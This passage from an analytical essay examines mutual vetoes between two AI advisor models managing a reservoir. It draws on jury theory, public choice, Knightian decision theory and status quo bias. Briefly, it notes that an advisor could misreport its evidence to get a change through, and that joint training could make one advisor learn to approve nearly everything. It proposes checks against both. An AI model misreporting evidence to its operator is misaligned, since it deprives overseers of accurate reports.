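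p² + r × p(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, unanimity passes 72% of good actions and 12% of bad ones, instead of 64% and 4%. Shared errors thus weaken the bias toward inaction and the protection at the same time. At a correlation of 1, the second advisor adds nothing, and the rates return to 80% and 20%. (Language models do share many of their errors, as Li and Hai's own measurements confirm.)

If the correlation r is the same for good and bad actions, it multiplies both sides of the earlier inequality by 1 − r. The second veto then has less effect, but whether it is worth having does not change. That can change if the two correlations differ. Suppose the models make mistakes on ordinary days for separate reasons but misread the same rare kind of storm. The correlation might be 0.2 for good actions and 0.8 for bad ones. Unanimity would then pass 67% of good actions and 17% of bad ones, so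 the second veto would block another 13% of all good actions but only another 3% of all bad ones.

Li and Hai prove in their model that adding vetoes without limit eventually leads to the rejection of everything. This holds even when the advisors are correlated, as long as they are not perfect copies of each other.

### When the advisors approve opposite things

Opposed priorities can push the correlation below zero. Two advisors cannot both approve more often than the stricter one approves alone. If their approval rates are a and b, the rate at which both approve also cannot fall below a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. (Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.) Two advisors that each approve half of all proposals might therefore jointly approve anywhere from none to half of them. The figure of 25 projects out of 100 in Csaszar's simplest example holds when the two advisors'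 decisions are independent.

The reservoir can produce the lowest figure, which is zero. At a target of 60%, the flood advisor approves only lower levels and the supply advisor only higher ones. If proposals are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, each advisor approves half of them, but no proposal gets both approvals. An operator who tests the two models separately would see each approve half the proposals, and could easily expect a quarter to pass.

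Advisors can have conflicting priorities and also make mistakes. Suppose 100 proposals would all improve the operator's overall balance of flood damage against water shortage. Of these, 40 serve both priorities, 30 improve flood safety but reduce supply somewhat, and 30 do the reverse. Advisors that never made mistakes would pass the first 40 and block the other 60.

Now suppose that each advisor independently passes 80% of the actions that serve its priority and 20% of those that harm it. On average, 25.6 of the 40 shared proposals pass. A contested proposal serves one advisor's priority and harms the other's, so it passes only if the first advisor judges it correctly and the second judges it wrongly. This happens 16% of the time, so 9.6 of the 60 contested proposals pass on average. About 35 of the 100 good actions therefore pass, compared with 40 for perfect advisors.

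In this example, conflict between the advisors' priorities causes nearly all of the loss. Mistakes block some proposals that both advisors should have approved, but they also let through some that one of them should have blocked. Making both models perfectly accurate would recover only five of the 65 lost actions. Mistakes would account for more of the loss if more proposals served both priorities, so an operator would want to know what share of proposals do before paying for better models.

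### When agreement is suspicious

Two approvals are strong evidence that an action is good if the advisors' mistakes are independent. Suppose half of the proposed actions are good, and each advisor approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An action that both approve is then 94% likely to be good. But if in 5% of cases a hidden fault, such as a stuck gauge that both advisors read, makes them both approve whether or not the action is good, that likelihood falls to 88%.

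Adding advisors does not solve this. Three approvals out of three give 90%, but five out of five give slightly less than two out of two, because the longer a run of approvals is, the more likely it is to come from the fault. Four approvals and one block give more than 98%, because the fault would have produced five approvals, so the block rules it out.

Ancient Jewish law contains a rule with this pattern. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases before 23 judges, and according to the Talmud, the defendant went free if all of them voted to convict. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show how the rule could make statistical sense. They assume that a judge normally votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are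 biased and half of all defendants are guilty, guilt is about 99% likely when 20 of the 23 judges vote to convict, but only about 59% likely when all 23 do.

Gunn and colleagues find the same effect in police line-ups. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%, however many agree. They caution that the exact curve for the Sanhedrin is unlikely to be right, because judges talk to each other and the 95% figure is arbitrary.

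Other explanations for the rule assume different faults. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers a ruler who has taken control of the court and wants a particular person condemned. Such a court convicts unanimously, so a lone dissent suggests that the judges were free. An attacker who feeds every AI advisor the same doctored data would be roughly equivalent to this ruler. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) assumes jurors are keener to convict than the lawmaker is, and finds that the best rule convicts only when the number of votes to convict is neither too low nor too high.

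Dewan also reports a simpler reason from the medieval jurist Maimonides, that a capital court must include someone who would argue for the defendant. Two advisors with opposed priorities nearly meet that requirement by design.

When an operator has two advisors, their joint approval is still the best evidence available, so the operator should not copy the Sanhedrin and reject whatever both approve. Dewan points out that this reversal needs at least three judges. With two, the only alternative to full agreement is a split, which is no evidence either way when the judges are equally accurate on guilty and innocent defendants. The operator should, however, trust joint approval less if the advisors share inputs. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of AI judges that check facts without looking them up. It calls cases where every judge accepts the same false claim "false consensus" and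 proposes a test for when a panel's agreement is too risky to accept without checking a trusted reference.

Opposed priorities also give the operator a check that a court lacks. When the target is 60%, advisors that judge correctly cannot both approve a different level. If both approve a move to 70%, either the flood advisor has made a mistake or a new forecast has raised its ideal level, and the operator should find out which before moving the gates. Joint approval of a move from 90% to 75% doesn't suggest a mistake or a new forecast, because both advisors gain from it.

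## Do advisors judge differently once each holds a veto?

The calculations so far kept each advisor's pass rate fixed, whether it decided alone or shared the decision. But an advisor that takes the second veto into account has a reason to be more lenient, because its approval alone can no longer cause a bad action. That leniency could allow some of the good actions that the unanimity rule would otherwise block.

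### Voting as if the others had approved

Under unanimity, an advisor's vote changes the result only if every other advisor approves. Theorists call a voter pivotal when its vote decides the result. A strategic voter works out what must be true if it is pivotal and votes on that basis, while a sincere voter relies on its own evidence alone.

Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each advisor gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 80% of the time. An advisor with an unfavourable signal, judging alone, puts the chance that the action is good at 20%. If there is one other advisor and it votes sincerely, the first advisor's vote matters only when the other's signal is favourable. The two signals cancel, and the chance returns to 50%. With two other advisors, there are two favourable signals against one unfavourable one, and the chance is

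(0.2 × 0.8²) / (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.8

An advisor that favors any action more likely to be good than bad would then approve, even though its own evidence is against the action. With four other advisors, the chance that the action is good is above 98%.

Two advisors are therefore something of a special case. Suppose both want an action only when its chance of being good exceeds a threshold between 50% and 94%. Each then does best to follow its own signal, because the chance is 50% when the signals conflict and 94% when both are favourable. The second veto can still make an advisor more lenient. With a threshold of 90%, an advisor deciding alone would block the action even on a favourable signal, because the chance would be only 80%. With a second veto, it can approve, because the action will go ahead only if the other signal is favourable too.

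The result is less welcome when the thresholds differ. In the committee model from the first section, one member approved when the chance that an action was good exceeded 0.3, and another when it exceeded 0.7. If the stricter member follows its signal, the lenient one should always approve. Its vote matters only when the stricter member approves, and the action then has a 50% chance of being good even if the lenient member's own signal is unfavourable. The stricter member therefore decides alone, although both hold a veto. The pair passes 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, instead of the 64% and 4% it would pass if both followed their own signals.

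### Why unanimous juries might convict more innocent people

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries. It shows that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity requirement can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, although people usually expect it to protect innocent defendants while freeing more guilty ones. Under unanimity, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. Many other rules, including simple majority, make both errors much less likely.

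Strategic jurors don't simply all vote to convict. If they did, their votes would reveal nothing, and nobody could infer guilt from them. In equilibrium, meaning that no juror could do better by changing only their own vote, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict some of the time. For advisors with 80% accurate signals and a threshold of 50%, that happens 29% of the time in a panel of three and 56% of the time in a panel of five:

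| Panel and rule | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity, sincere | 51% | 0.8% |
| Three, unanimity, strategic | 63% | 8% |
| Five, unanimity, sincere | 33% | 0.03% |
| Five, unanimity, strategic | 63% | 11% |
| Five, simple majority | 94% | 6% |

Strategic voting reduces the bias toward inaction by nearly doubling the share of good actions that a panel of five passes. It also removes most of the protection against bad actions, and the panel blocks more good actions and passes more bad ones than a simple majority would. As the panel grows, the share of bad actions that pass rises toward 16%.

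The model assumes that the jurors would all want the same verdict if they knew the facts. They receive private, independent signals, vote once without talking, and acquit unless all of them vote to convict. Each juror also has to work out what the others' votes imply and expect the others to do the same. Feddersen said in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that this is an abstract model of incentives. It is not meant to describe how people actually reason or to make a case for abolishing unanimous verdicts.

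*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that the poor result is not a general fault of unanimity. The rule puts all the weight on the most unfavourable signals, so its performance depends on how informative those signals can be. In the 80% example, the worst signal is only 4 to 1 against the action, and two approvals, together 16 to 1 in favour, outweigh it. A flood model with evidence 100 to 1 against a release would still block the release.

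### Mistrials and discussion

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added two features of real trials that the model had left out. The first is the mistrial. According to Povilonis (2026), 49 American states require unanimity in serious criminal cases to acquit as well as to convict, and a jury that can do neither is hung. If a juror with doubts assumes that everyone else will convict, a vote to acquit therefore leads to a mistrial instead of freeing a probably guilty person. Prosecutors can usually try again after a mistrial. Coughlan proves that under fairly general conditions sincere voting is then an equilibrium, and unanimity minimises the probability of a trial error.

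This defence doesn't apply to the current reservoir setup. When the flood advisor blocks a change, the default stays in force, which corresponds to an acquittal. A split vote would be more like a mistrial if the operator left the decision open and asked both advisors again after the next forecast.

Coughlan also lets jurors communicate through a non-binding straw poll before the vote. If all the jurors would want the same verdict on the same evidence, they have no reason to mislead each other, and their pooled evidence determines the verdict under any voting rule. But if they are known to have different standards of proof, they may not report their evidence honestly.

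Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show why a veto gives advisors more reason to misreport their evidence. Suppose the flood advisor approves a change only if both advisors' signals are favourable, while the supply advisor needs only one favourable signal. The supply advisor's own signal is unfavourable. Its report matters only if the flood advisor's signal is favourable, because otherwise the flood advisor blocks the change anyway. In that case the supply advisor wants the change, but an honest report would stop it and a false one would get it through. Lying also carries no risk, because the supply advisor can still block the change if it learns something that changes its verdict. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, members fully share their evidence only if everyone knows that they all have identical preferences.

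Under majority rule, a lie can backfire if the members are unsure of each other's standards. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example, a cautious juror convicts only if all three jurors' signals indicate guilt, and a less cautious one convicts if at least one does. A less cautious juror who falsely reports evidence of guilt might persuade two cautious jurors to convict, as the liar wants. But the lie might instead persuade two less cautious jurors to convict when all three signals indicate innocence, and the liar's single vote could not stop them. With signals that are 80% accurate, both types do better by reporting honestly as long as the chance that any other juror is cautious lies between about 36% and 64%.

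*Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information* covers the case closest to two advisors: two players who must both agree to form a partnership, and who differ privately in how much they mind each kind of error. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, summarise its result as partial honesty. The players share only some of their information, but talking still helps.

Gerardi and Yariv allow any form of discussion among three or more jurors, and find that every voting rule short of unanimity then makes the same set of outcomes possible. The jurors can agree on a verdict and all vote for it, and since no single vote can overturn it, no juror gains by voting differently. Under unanimity a single juror can break the agreement, so fewer outcomes are possible. This equivalence doesn't help with two advisors, because "both must approve" and "either may approve" are both unanimity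 rules, one for acting and the other for refusing to act. Having fewer possible outcomes isn't always a loss, since some of the missing ones are agreements that a juror would have regretted.

All these results concern messages that nobody can check. But an operator can make the supply model attach the gauge readings and forecasts behind its report, which makes it much harder for the model to present unfavourable evidence as favourable.

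### What people do when the threshold changes

People vote strategically to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a laboratory task with the same structure as a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. According to Gerardi and Yariv, when the groups held a straw poll first, people tended to reveal their evidence, but less fully than Coughlan's theory implies.

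The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson saw the same effect in practice. Its partners thought they were missing good investments because too many of them had to agree, so the firm let any one partner's vote trigger an investment. The partners then became much less willing to vote yes. Piezunka and Schilke describe this case in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, then report ten experiments in which students and working professionals voted on nine real start-ups whose identities were disguised. Four of the start-ups had later grown and five had failed.

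In the first experiment, 140 MBA students voted in teams that gained two points for backing a success and lost one for backing a failure. Students supported an average of 2.86 of the nine ventures when one yes vote was enough to invest, and 3.89 when two were needed. In another experiment, with 351 people, the averages were 3.74, 4.22 and 4.65 when one, two and three yes votes were needed, respectively.

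The experiment closest to a mutual veto described the rule by the number of no votes needed to block an investment. People supported 5.26 ventures (58%) when one no vote was enough and 4.66 (52%) when it took three. This difference is real but small compared with the effect of the veto itself. If two people each independently supported 52% of ventures, they would both support 27%. If each supported 58%, they would both support 34%, still well below what either would have approved alone.

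INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Strategic Decisions Together*, an account of the research for managers, warns that lowering a threshold may not increase investment. The team-level evidence for this is thin. Piezunka and Schilke pooled 50 teams and found no statistically significant difference in the number of investments between thresholds of one and two (p = 0.09), which is weak evidence that the two effects cancel. Both thresholds were low, and a single yes carries the most weight at low thresholds. More yes votes also do not mean better judgement, since people with a veto supported more ventures than had actually succeeded.

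The experiments are more convincing about the cause. Before voting under the one-yes rule, some participants wrote about what it would mean if theirs were the only yes. They supported 3.45 ventures, against 3.84 for participants who wrote about something else. In another experiment, the threshold had no detectable effect on votes about companies that participants had been told they knew more about than their teammates did. A flood model with its own storm forecasts would thus have less reason to defer on flood risk than one working from the same public data as the supply model. Discussion before the vote weakened the threshold's effect but did not remove it.

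### Leniency depends on a shared goal

Everyone in the venture experiments wanted a high team score, so a teammate's yes was evidence about something the voter cared about. When advisors have opposed priorities, the other's yes may not be. If the target is 60% and someone proposes 70%, the flood advisor loses by its own standard however confident the supply advisor is, so assuming the supply advisor's approval gives it no reason to approve. That approval can even count against a proposal. If a complicated release schedule has an uncertain effect on the water level, the supply advisor's approval suggests that the level will rise, so a strategic flood advisor should become stricter.

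In Ali's bargaining games, where payoffs conflicted in this way, the language models showed no leniency toward harmful offers. Besides the 83 already mentioned, the losing side vetoed all 82 in an earlier set of 60 games. In the games that compared voting rules, the losing representatives voted against all 15 harmful deals under majority rule, even though they had no veto, and the same votes would have blocked those deals under unanimity. However, the voters knew their exact payoffs, so they had nothing to infer from each other's votes.

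Leniency can therefore offset the bias toward inaction only when the advisors disagree about facts. In the earlier example of 100 good proposals, mistakes blocked about 14 of the 40 that served both priorities, and more lenient advisors could approve some of those. They would have no reason to approve the other 60, because each really harmed one advisor's priority.

Whether language models reason about being pivotal is a separate question from whether they vote for their own side. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 small elections that tests whether a model can find a dishonest ballot that gets it a better result. The model sees everyone else's ballots, so the benchmark tests whether it can work out the consequences of a vote, not what it might infer from votes it cannot see. The benchmark covers five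 voting rules, but not unanimity.

A model with no information about the second veto can't take it into account, and INSEAD Knowledge suggests hiding the threshold from human voters for much the same reason. But leniency could also come from training. If designers rewarded both advisors for the results of their joint decisions, training would favour whichever voting pattern scored best, and one advisor might learn to approve nearly everything. An operator can test for both causes by giving each model the same proposals with and without mentioning the other's veto, and by comparing its approval rate before and after joint training.

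## Is doing nothing a neutral default?

Under unanimity, a proposal that really harms one advisor's priority fails even if the advisors vote leniently. A defender of the rule would say that it should fail, because the side that stood to lose never agreed to it. This argument assumes that keeping the default imposes no loss on anyone, which is hard to believe when rain is filling a reservoir and doing nothing could let it overflow.

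### The argument from consent

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments approve public spending only by a near-unanimous vote. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a general theory on the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* defines an external cost as a loss that other people's behaviour causes someone who can neither prevent it nor claim compensation. A factory's smoke imposes such a cost on its neighbours, and a majority imposes one on a taxpayer who voted against the tax. The more people who must agree before the group acts, the fewer unwelcome decisions each member can expect. If everyone must agree, the expected external cost is zero, because nobody would knowingly approve an uncompensated loss to themselves.

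At the other extreme, any single member could commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets all the benefit of the repairs they order but pays only a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads.

A veto can also make people willing to share control. Wicksell thought spending plans that could not win even a majority under ordinary taxes might pass quickly under a rule of near-unanimity. Similarly, a flood agency that would never put its gates under majority control might accept joint control if it kept a veto.

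Buchanan and Tullock did not conclude that everyday decisions should need unanimity. They set the harm from unwanted decisions against the cost of reaching a decision at all, which includes the value of bargains that never happen. That second cost climbs steeply near unanimity, because each member then controls a consent that the others can't replace and can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Some invented figures for one member of a group of five show how the balance can shift:

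| Approvals needed | Harm from unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total | Total if the harm were ten times greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 401 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 127 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Four approvals are best in the first case and five in the second, although agreement is equally hard to reach in both. Buchanan and Tullock's example of severe harm is zoning, where a town may require nearly all neighbouring owners to consent before it changes a plot's permitted use. The theory gives no special status to a simple majority.

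They expected small groups to reach unanimity fairly easily, and two AI models can exchange offers in seconds. But when the target lies between the advisors' ideals, no change to its level would suit both of them, however long they negotiate. The rule's drawback is then that it prevents change.

The theory also assumes that people choose a voting rule before they know which side of later votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock warn that the theory has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions, where one coalition already has the advantage. The flood advisor and the supply advisor take highly predictable sides. The operator is responsible for both floods and shortages, and so is closer to the person the theory describes and a better judge of whether the advisors should have vetoes.

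### Losses from a failed vote

Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. He cited the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that government inaction "is as much a choice of policy" as action. When a proposal fails, the people who wanted it must live under a policy they didn't approve.

When two advisors split, any outcome goes against exactly one of them. Suppose each independently favours half of all proposals. They split half the time, so each is on the losing side a quarter of the time on average, whether splits are settled by the unanimity rule or a coin toss. The only difference is that under unanimity the losing advisor is always the one who wanted to act. With five such advisors, an average of 2.3 are on the losing side per proposal under unanimity, compared with 1.6 under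 simple majority.

The consent argument therefore needs a reason to treat an unwanted action as worse than an unwanted failure to act. Sometimes there is one, but Rae gives an example where it would be hard to find. A strict consent rule entitles someone to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat, even if selling it would feed another person's sick child.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock answer part of this by pointing out that winners can compensate losers. If the smoke costs the residents more than a cleaner chimney would cost the factory, the residents can pay for the equipment through a tax, and everyone can vote in favour. If no such payment could win everyone's consent even when bargaining took no time or effort, then in their view the harm was not a real externality.

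But the residents pay in this example only because the factory started with a right to pollute. If the default were clean air, the factory would need the residents' consent and would have to pay them. The voting rule is the same in both cases, and the default determines who pays. Compensation also helps less in the reservoir case, because the two models have no money to offer each other.

Some of this dispute is about how to classify costs. Buchanan and Tullock count a failure to act as a cost, but they include bargains that never happen in the cost of reaching decisions. External costs can therefore fall to zero at unanimity while people still suffer because proposals failed. Anyone who cites that zero to defend a mutual veto has to cite the decision costs too.

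### Two defaults for a rising reservoir

Suppose the reservoir is 60% full and rain raises it by 3 percentage points a day. Each morning the operator may propose a different level for that evening, and each advisor compares the proposal with what would happen otherwise.

If the default is to leave the gates alone, the level will be 63% by the first evening. The operator proposes opening the gates to hold it at 60%. The flood advisor approves, but 63% is closer to the supply advisor's ideal, so the supply advisor blocks the proposal. The same thing happens every morning until the level is 78%. The rain would then take it to 81%, and both advisors approve opening the gates just enough to stop it at 80%.

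If the default is to hold the level, the gates open automatically to release whatever the rain adds. The operator then needs both advisors' approval to keep any of the water. The flood advisor blocks every such proposal, and the reservoir stays at 60%.

After a week of the same rain, with the same advisors and voting rule, the water level is 80% if the default is to leave the gates alone and 60% if the default is to keep the level unchanged. Either default could be called "doing nothing". Leaving the gates alone doesn't always favour supply. If the town's water use lowered the level by 3 points a day in a dry spell, the flood advisor would block any cut in releases until the level neared 40%.

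Rae notes that Wicksell's own scheme required unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it, so its default was no spending rather than the status quo. Under a strict version, one opponent could end a programme that had run for decades.

### One person with several forecasts

A single decision-maker can behave much like a pair of advisors with vetoes. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) proposes a theory of choice for people who cannot settle on one probability for an event, a condition the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. Bewley drops this assumption. In his theory, a person holds several probability estimates and prefers one option to another only if it does better on every estimate. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person leaves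 the status quo only for an option they prefer to it.

Suppose an operator with no advisors takes seriously three estimates of the chance of a major storm: 5%, 10% and 30%. Raising the target would provide water worth 10 units but cause 60 units of damage in a storm. If the chance of a storm is p, raising the target is worth 10 − 60p, which is +7, +4 or −8 on the three estimates. The estimates don't all favour the change, so the operator leaves the target alone. If the target were already high, lowering it would be worth −7, −4 or +8, so the operator would leave it alone too.

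If three advisors each held one of these estimates and had a veto, the result would be the same. Bewley's decision-maker moves from the status quo s to an action a only if

min over p of Eₚ[u(a) − u(s)] > 0

where Eₚ is the expected value on estimate p and u is the score of the outcome. A group under unanimity moves only if

min over i of [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(s)] > 0

where uᵢ is advisor i's score. In both cases the least favourable judgement decides. Hill (2018) makes the same connection from the other direction, observing that incomplete preferences arise naturally in groups. What differs is whether evidence can help. A forecast that ruled out any chance above 16% would make Bewley's operator raise the target, but no forecast does the same for two advisors who already agree on the odds and want different levels.

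Inertia is different from pessimism, though the two are easy to confuse. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, contrasts Bewley's theory with that of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which the decision-maker has complete preferences and judges each option by its least favourable estimate. That estimate is −8 for the high target and 0 for the low target, so an operator following Gilboa and Schmeidler would choose the low target regardless of the starting level. Bewley's operator would keep whichever target was already in force. A mutual veto works like Bewley's rule, so an operator who is mainly afraid of floods should not expect it to make the reservoir safer.

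A reviewer of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the journal version of the Bewley paper, described the article's central problem as making the inertia assumption precise and defending its rationality. The best argument that inertia is rational concerns sequences of choices. People who feel free to take either of two options they cannot rank can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose the reservoir's target is 82% and either advisor can authorise a change. If the flood advisor authorises a move to 60% and the supply advisor then authorises a move to 85%, both will consider the new target worse than the original 82%. This cannot happen if every step must improve matters on all estimates, or for all advisors. According to the Reserve Bank paper, Bewley made the assumption to prevent such inconsistent sequences.

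This shows that inertia is consistent, but not that it is wise. Two operators with the same forecasts and values could keep different targets forever because they inherited different ones. If the operator in the example gave the three storm estimates equal weight, their average would be 15% and raising the target would be worth +1. An operator who sticks with the existing target gives up that gain every time the question comes up.

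Doing nothing can also prevent the operator from learning whether a change would work. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski argues that deferring to the status quo can stop a society from learning whether innovations work, and explores trying different policies side by side to find out. An operator of several similar reservoirs could try a higher target at one of them, although with a mutual veto both advisors would have to approve the trial.

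### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

So far each advisor has judged a proposal only by its immediate result. But a new target usually stays in force until someone changes it, so an advisor that looks ahead may block a change whose immediate result it would welcome.

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) illustrates this with government budgets. In a recession, both fiscal conservatives and liberals may want more spending. The conservatives may still refuse it, fearing that the liberals will veto any cut once the economy recovers. In a boom, the liberals may refuse a cut they would otherwise accept, fearing that the conservatives will veto any increase when the economy weakens again.

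The model has two players and two policies, left and right. Conditions change at random each period and shift both players' preferences. The policy in force changes only if both players agree, and the resulting policy becomes the next period's status quo. Each player therefore votes for the policy it would rather have as the status quo, unless the other policy is better for it today by more than some cutoff.

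In one worked example, both players prefer right on average, one strongly and the other slightly. They discount each later period by 5%. Their actual preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote for different policies in 77%. The player with the weak preference defends left as the status quo because the status quo matters only when the two disagree, and in those periods that player wants left.

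The effect reinforces itself because when players expect more disagreement, they expect a favourable status quo to last longer and so have more reason to defend it. Both then vote less flexibly and disagree more. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that players who are patient enough may never reach agreement, however similar their preferences are. If the default were the same in every period regardless of earlier votes, each player would vote for the policy it preferred at the time.

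In the reservoir example, suppose a dry forecast again raises the flood advisor's ideal to 65%, but only for one month. Moving the target from 60% to 68% would bring it 2 points closer to that ideal. Once the ideal returned to 40%, a target of 68% would be 8 points farther from it than 60%, and the supply advisor would block any attempt to lower the target. A flood advisor that counts later months should therefore block a change that both advisors would benefit from now.

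A model that scores only the next month's outcome would approve the change to 68%, which could then be hard to reverse. An advisor told to protect long-term flood safety is likely to veto more proposals, including temporary measures that its own forecast supports.

### The reversal test

People often favour an option merely because it is the current one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite a survey that asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's service. In the less reliable group, 58.3% chose to keep what they had and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The two groups could have had different needs, but Bostrom and Ord take this and many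 similar results as evidence of bias.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, we ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they are in effect saying that the current value is better than anything near it. Few values have that property, so they need to explain why this one does.

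At 60%, each advisor passes the test by itself, because it rejects either 50% or 70% and accepts the other. Together they reject both and so appear to fail, but neither prefers 60%. The unanimity rule combines two consistent judgements into a pattern that would look like bias in one person, and it would do the same at 50% or 75%. The two rejections are therefore not evidence that 60% is a good level. The test is more useful when the operator applies it to one judge at a time, such as a single model that rejects changes in both directions, or the operator's own view of the overall balance.

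Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping the status quo can be justified. The current setting may come from a process that favoured good settings, as evolution did for the size of the heart relative to the body, provided that conditions have not changed since. The cost of switching can also exceed the benefit, which may be a reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. To check whether such costs explain a refusal, they offer a second test, which supposes that outside events bring about the change and asks whether to reverse it. Suppose a leak threatens to lower the reservoir from 60% to 50%, and the operator diverts a stream into it to hold the level. Years later someone repairs the leak, and the level will rise to 70% if nobody intervenes. An operator who sees no reason to stop the rise should reconsider any earlier objection to a target of 70%. The flood advisor would advise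 stopping it, so its objection to 70% was not just attachment to 60%.

### When caution is right

Bostrom and Ord also accept that leaving things alone may be prudent if a change has small possible gains and very large possible losses. How prudent it is depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose a change to the reservoir has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units and a 20% chance of losing 30. Making it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average. If tomorrow's forecast will reveal whether the change is good, and a day's delay loses 1 unit, the operator can wait and make the change only if it is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 units on average. An advisor that blocks the change today therefore leaves the operator better off on average, even though the change is worth making on the present evidence.

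That conclusion is easy to overturn. If the loss from delay were 7 units, waiting would be worth only 1, and acting now would be better. If the operator could undo a bad change the next day, for a total loss of 2 instead of 30, acting now would be worth 7.6. If the default were dangerous, with a 10% chance that a day's delay would cause 60 units of flood damage, waiting would again be worth only 1. So the case for a veto is strongest where the harm from acting is irreversible, the default is safe and little is lost by waiting. The veto also helps only if someone asks again when the new forecast arrives, and the delay may gain nothing if the advisors disagree only about goals.

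Some designers have wanted this kind of asymmetry on a much larger scale. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", where those wishes agree. He wrote that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", where coherence means strong agreement among those extrapolated wishes. The AI would need less consensus to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to steer humanity into such a range. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would not justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying it.

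Under coherent extrapolated volition, the strength of an objection matters, which it doesn't under a mutual veto. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, refers to what most people would want, so it doesn't require unanimity either. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't simply favour inaction, because an AI that protects cheesecakes has to intervene. The nearest thing to a default applies when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. That default is sensible only if a suspended AI does no harm, and someone would have to check this separately for an AI on which other systems had come to depend.

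A reservoir operator has no safe default, because floods and releases can both be irreversible. The Army Corps of Engineers could not get back the water it released from Lake Mendocino before the drought. If it had kept the water and that had proved to be a mistake, the mistake would have been easier to correct, provided that the operators could still release the water safely before the next storm.

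## How much deadlock do legislatures and councils with vetoes show?

Legislatures, coalition governments and councils have worked with vetoes for centuries, but their records only partly show how often vetoes keep things as they are. The records mostly cover proposals that somebody thought worth making, and a proposal that everyone expects to fail rarely comes to a vote.

### Counting decisions that nobody put to a vote

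Suppose the reservoir's target is 60%, between the two advisors' ideals. An operator who doesn't know those ideals might propose a new level every week for a year and have all 52 proposals vetoed, while one who knows them would propose nothing. The target stays at 60% either way. The number of vetoes depends heavily on what the proposer knows and how willing it is to have proposals rejected, so there can be complete deadlock without any vetoes.

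Success rates have the same weakness. If an operator wants ten changes, sees that six are hopeless, proposes the other four and gets three, the approval rate is 75%, although the operator got only 30% of the changes it wanted. A proposal counted as a success can also be for less than the operator wanted. For example, an operator that wants to lower the target from 90% to 65% might propose 71% because it knows the supply advisor won't go below about 70%.

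The simplest measure of a legislature's output is the number of important laws it passes, but it ignores how many issues needed attention. A legislature that settles 12 of 20 pressing issues leaves 40% of them unresolved, while one that settles 12 of 40 leaves 70%. Dividing the number of issues settled by the number on the agenda fixes this, provided that someone can draw up the agenda without relying only on the bills that came to a vote. In *The Other Side of Gridlock*, Saeki instead examines the content of American laws from 1953 to 2006 and defines gridlock as an inability to change policy. By that definition, a legislature can pass laws and still be gridlocked if policy stays much the same.

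### The American Congress

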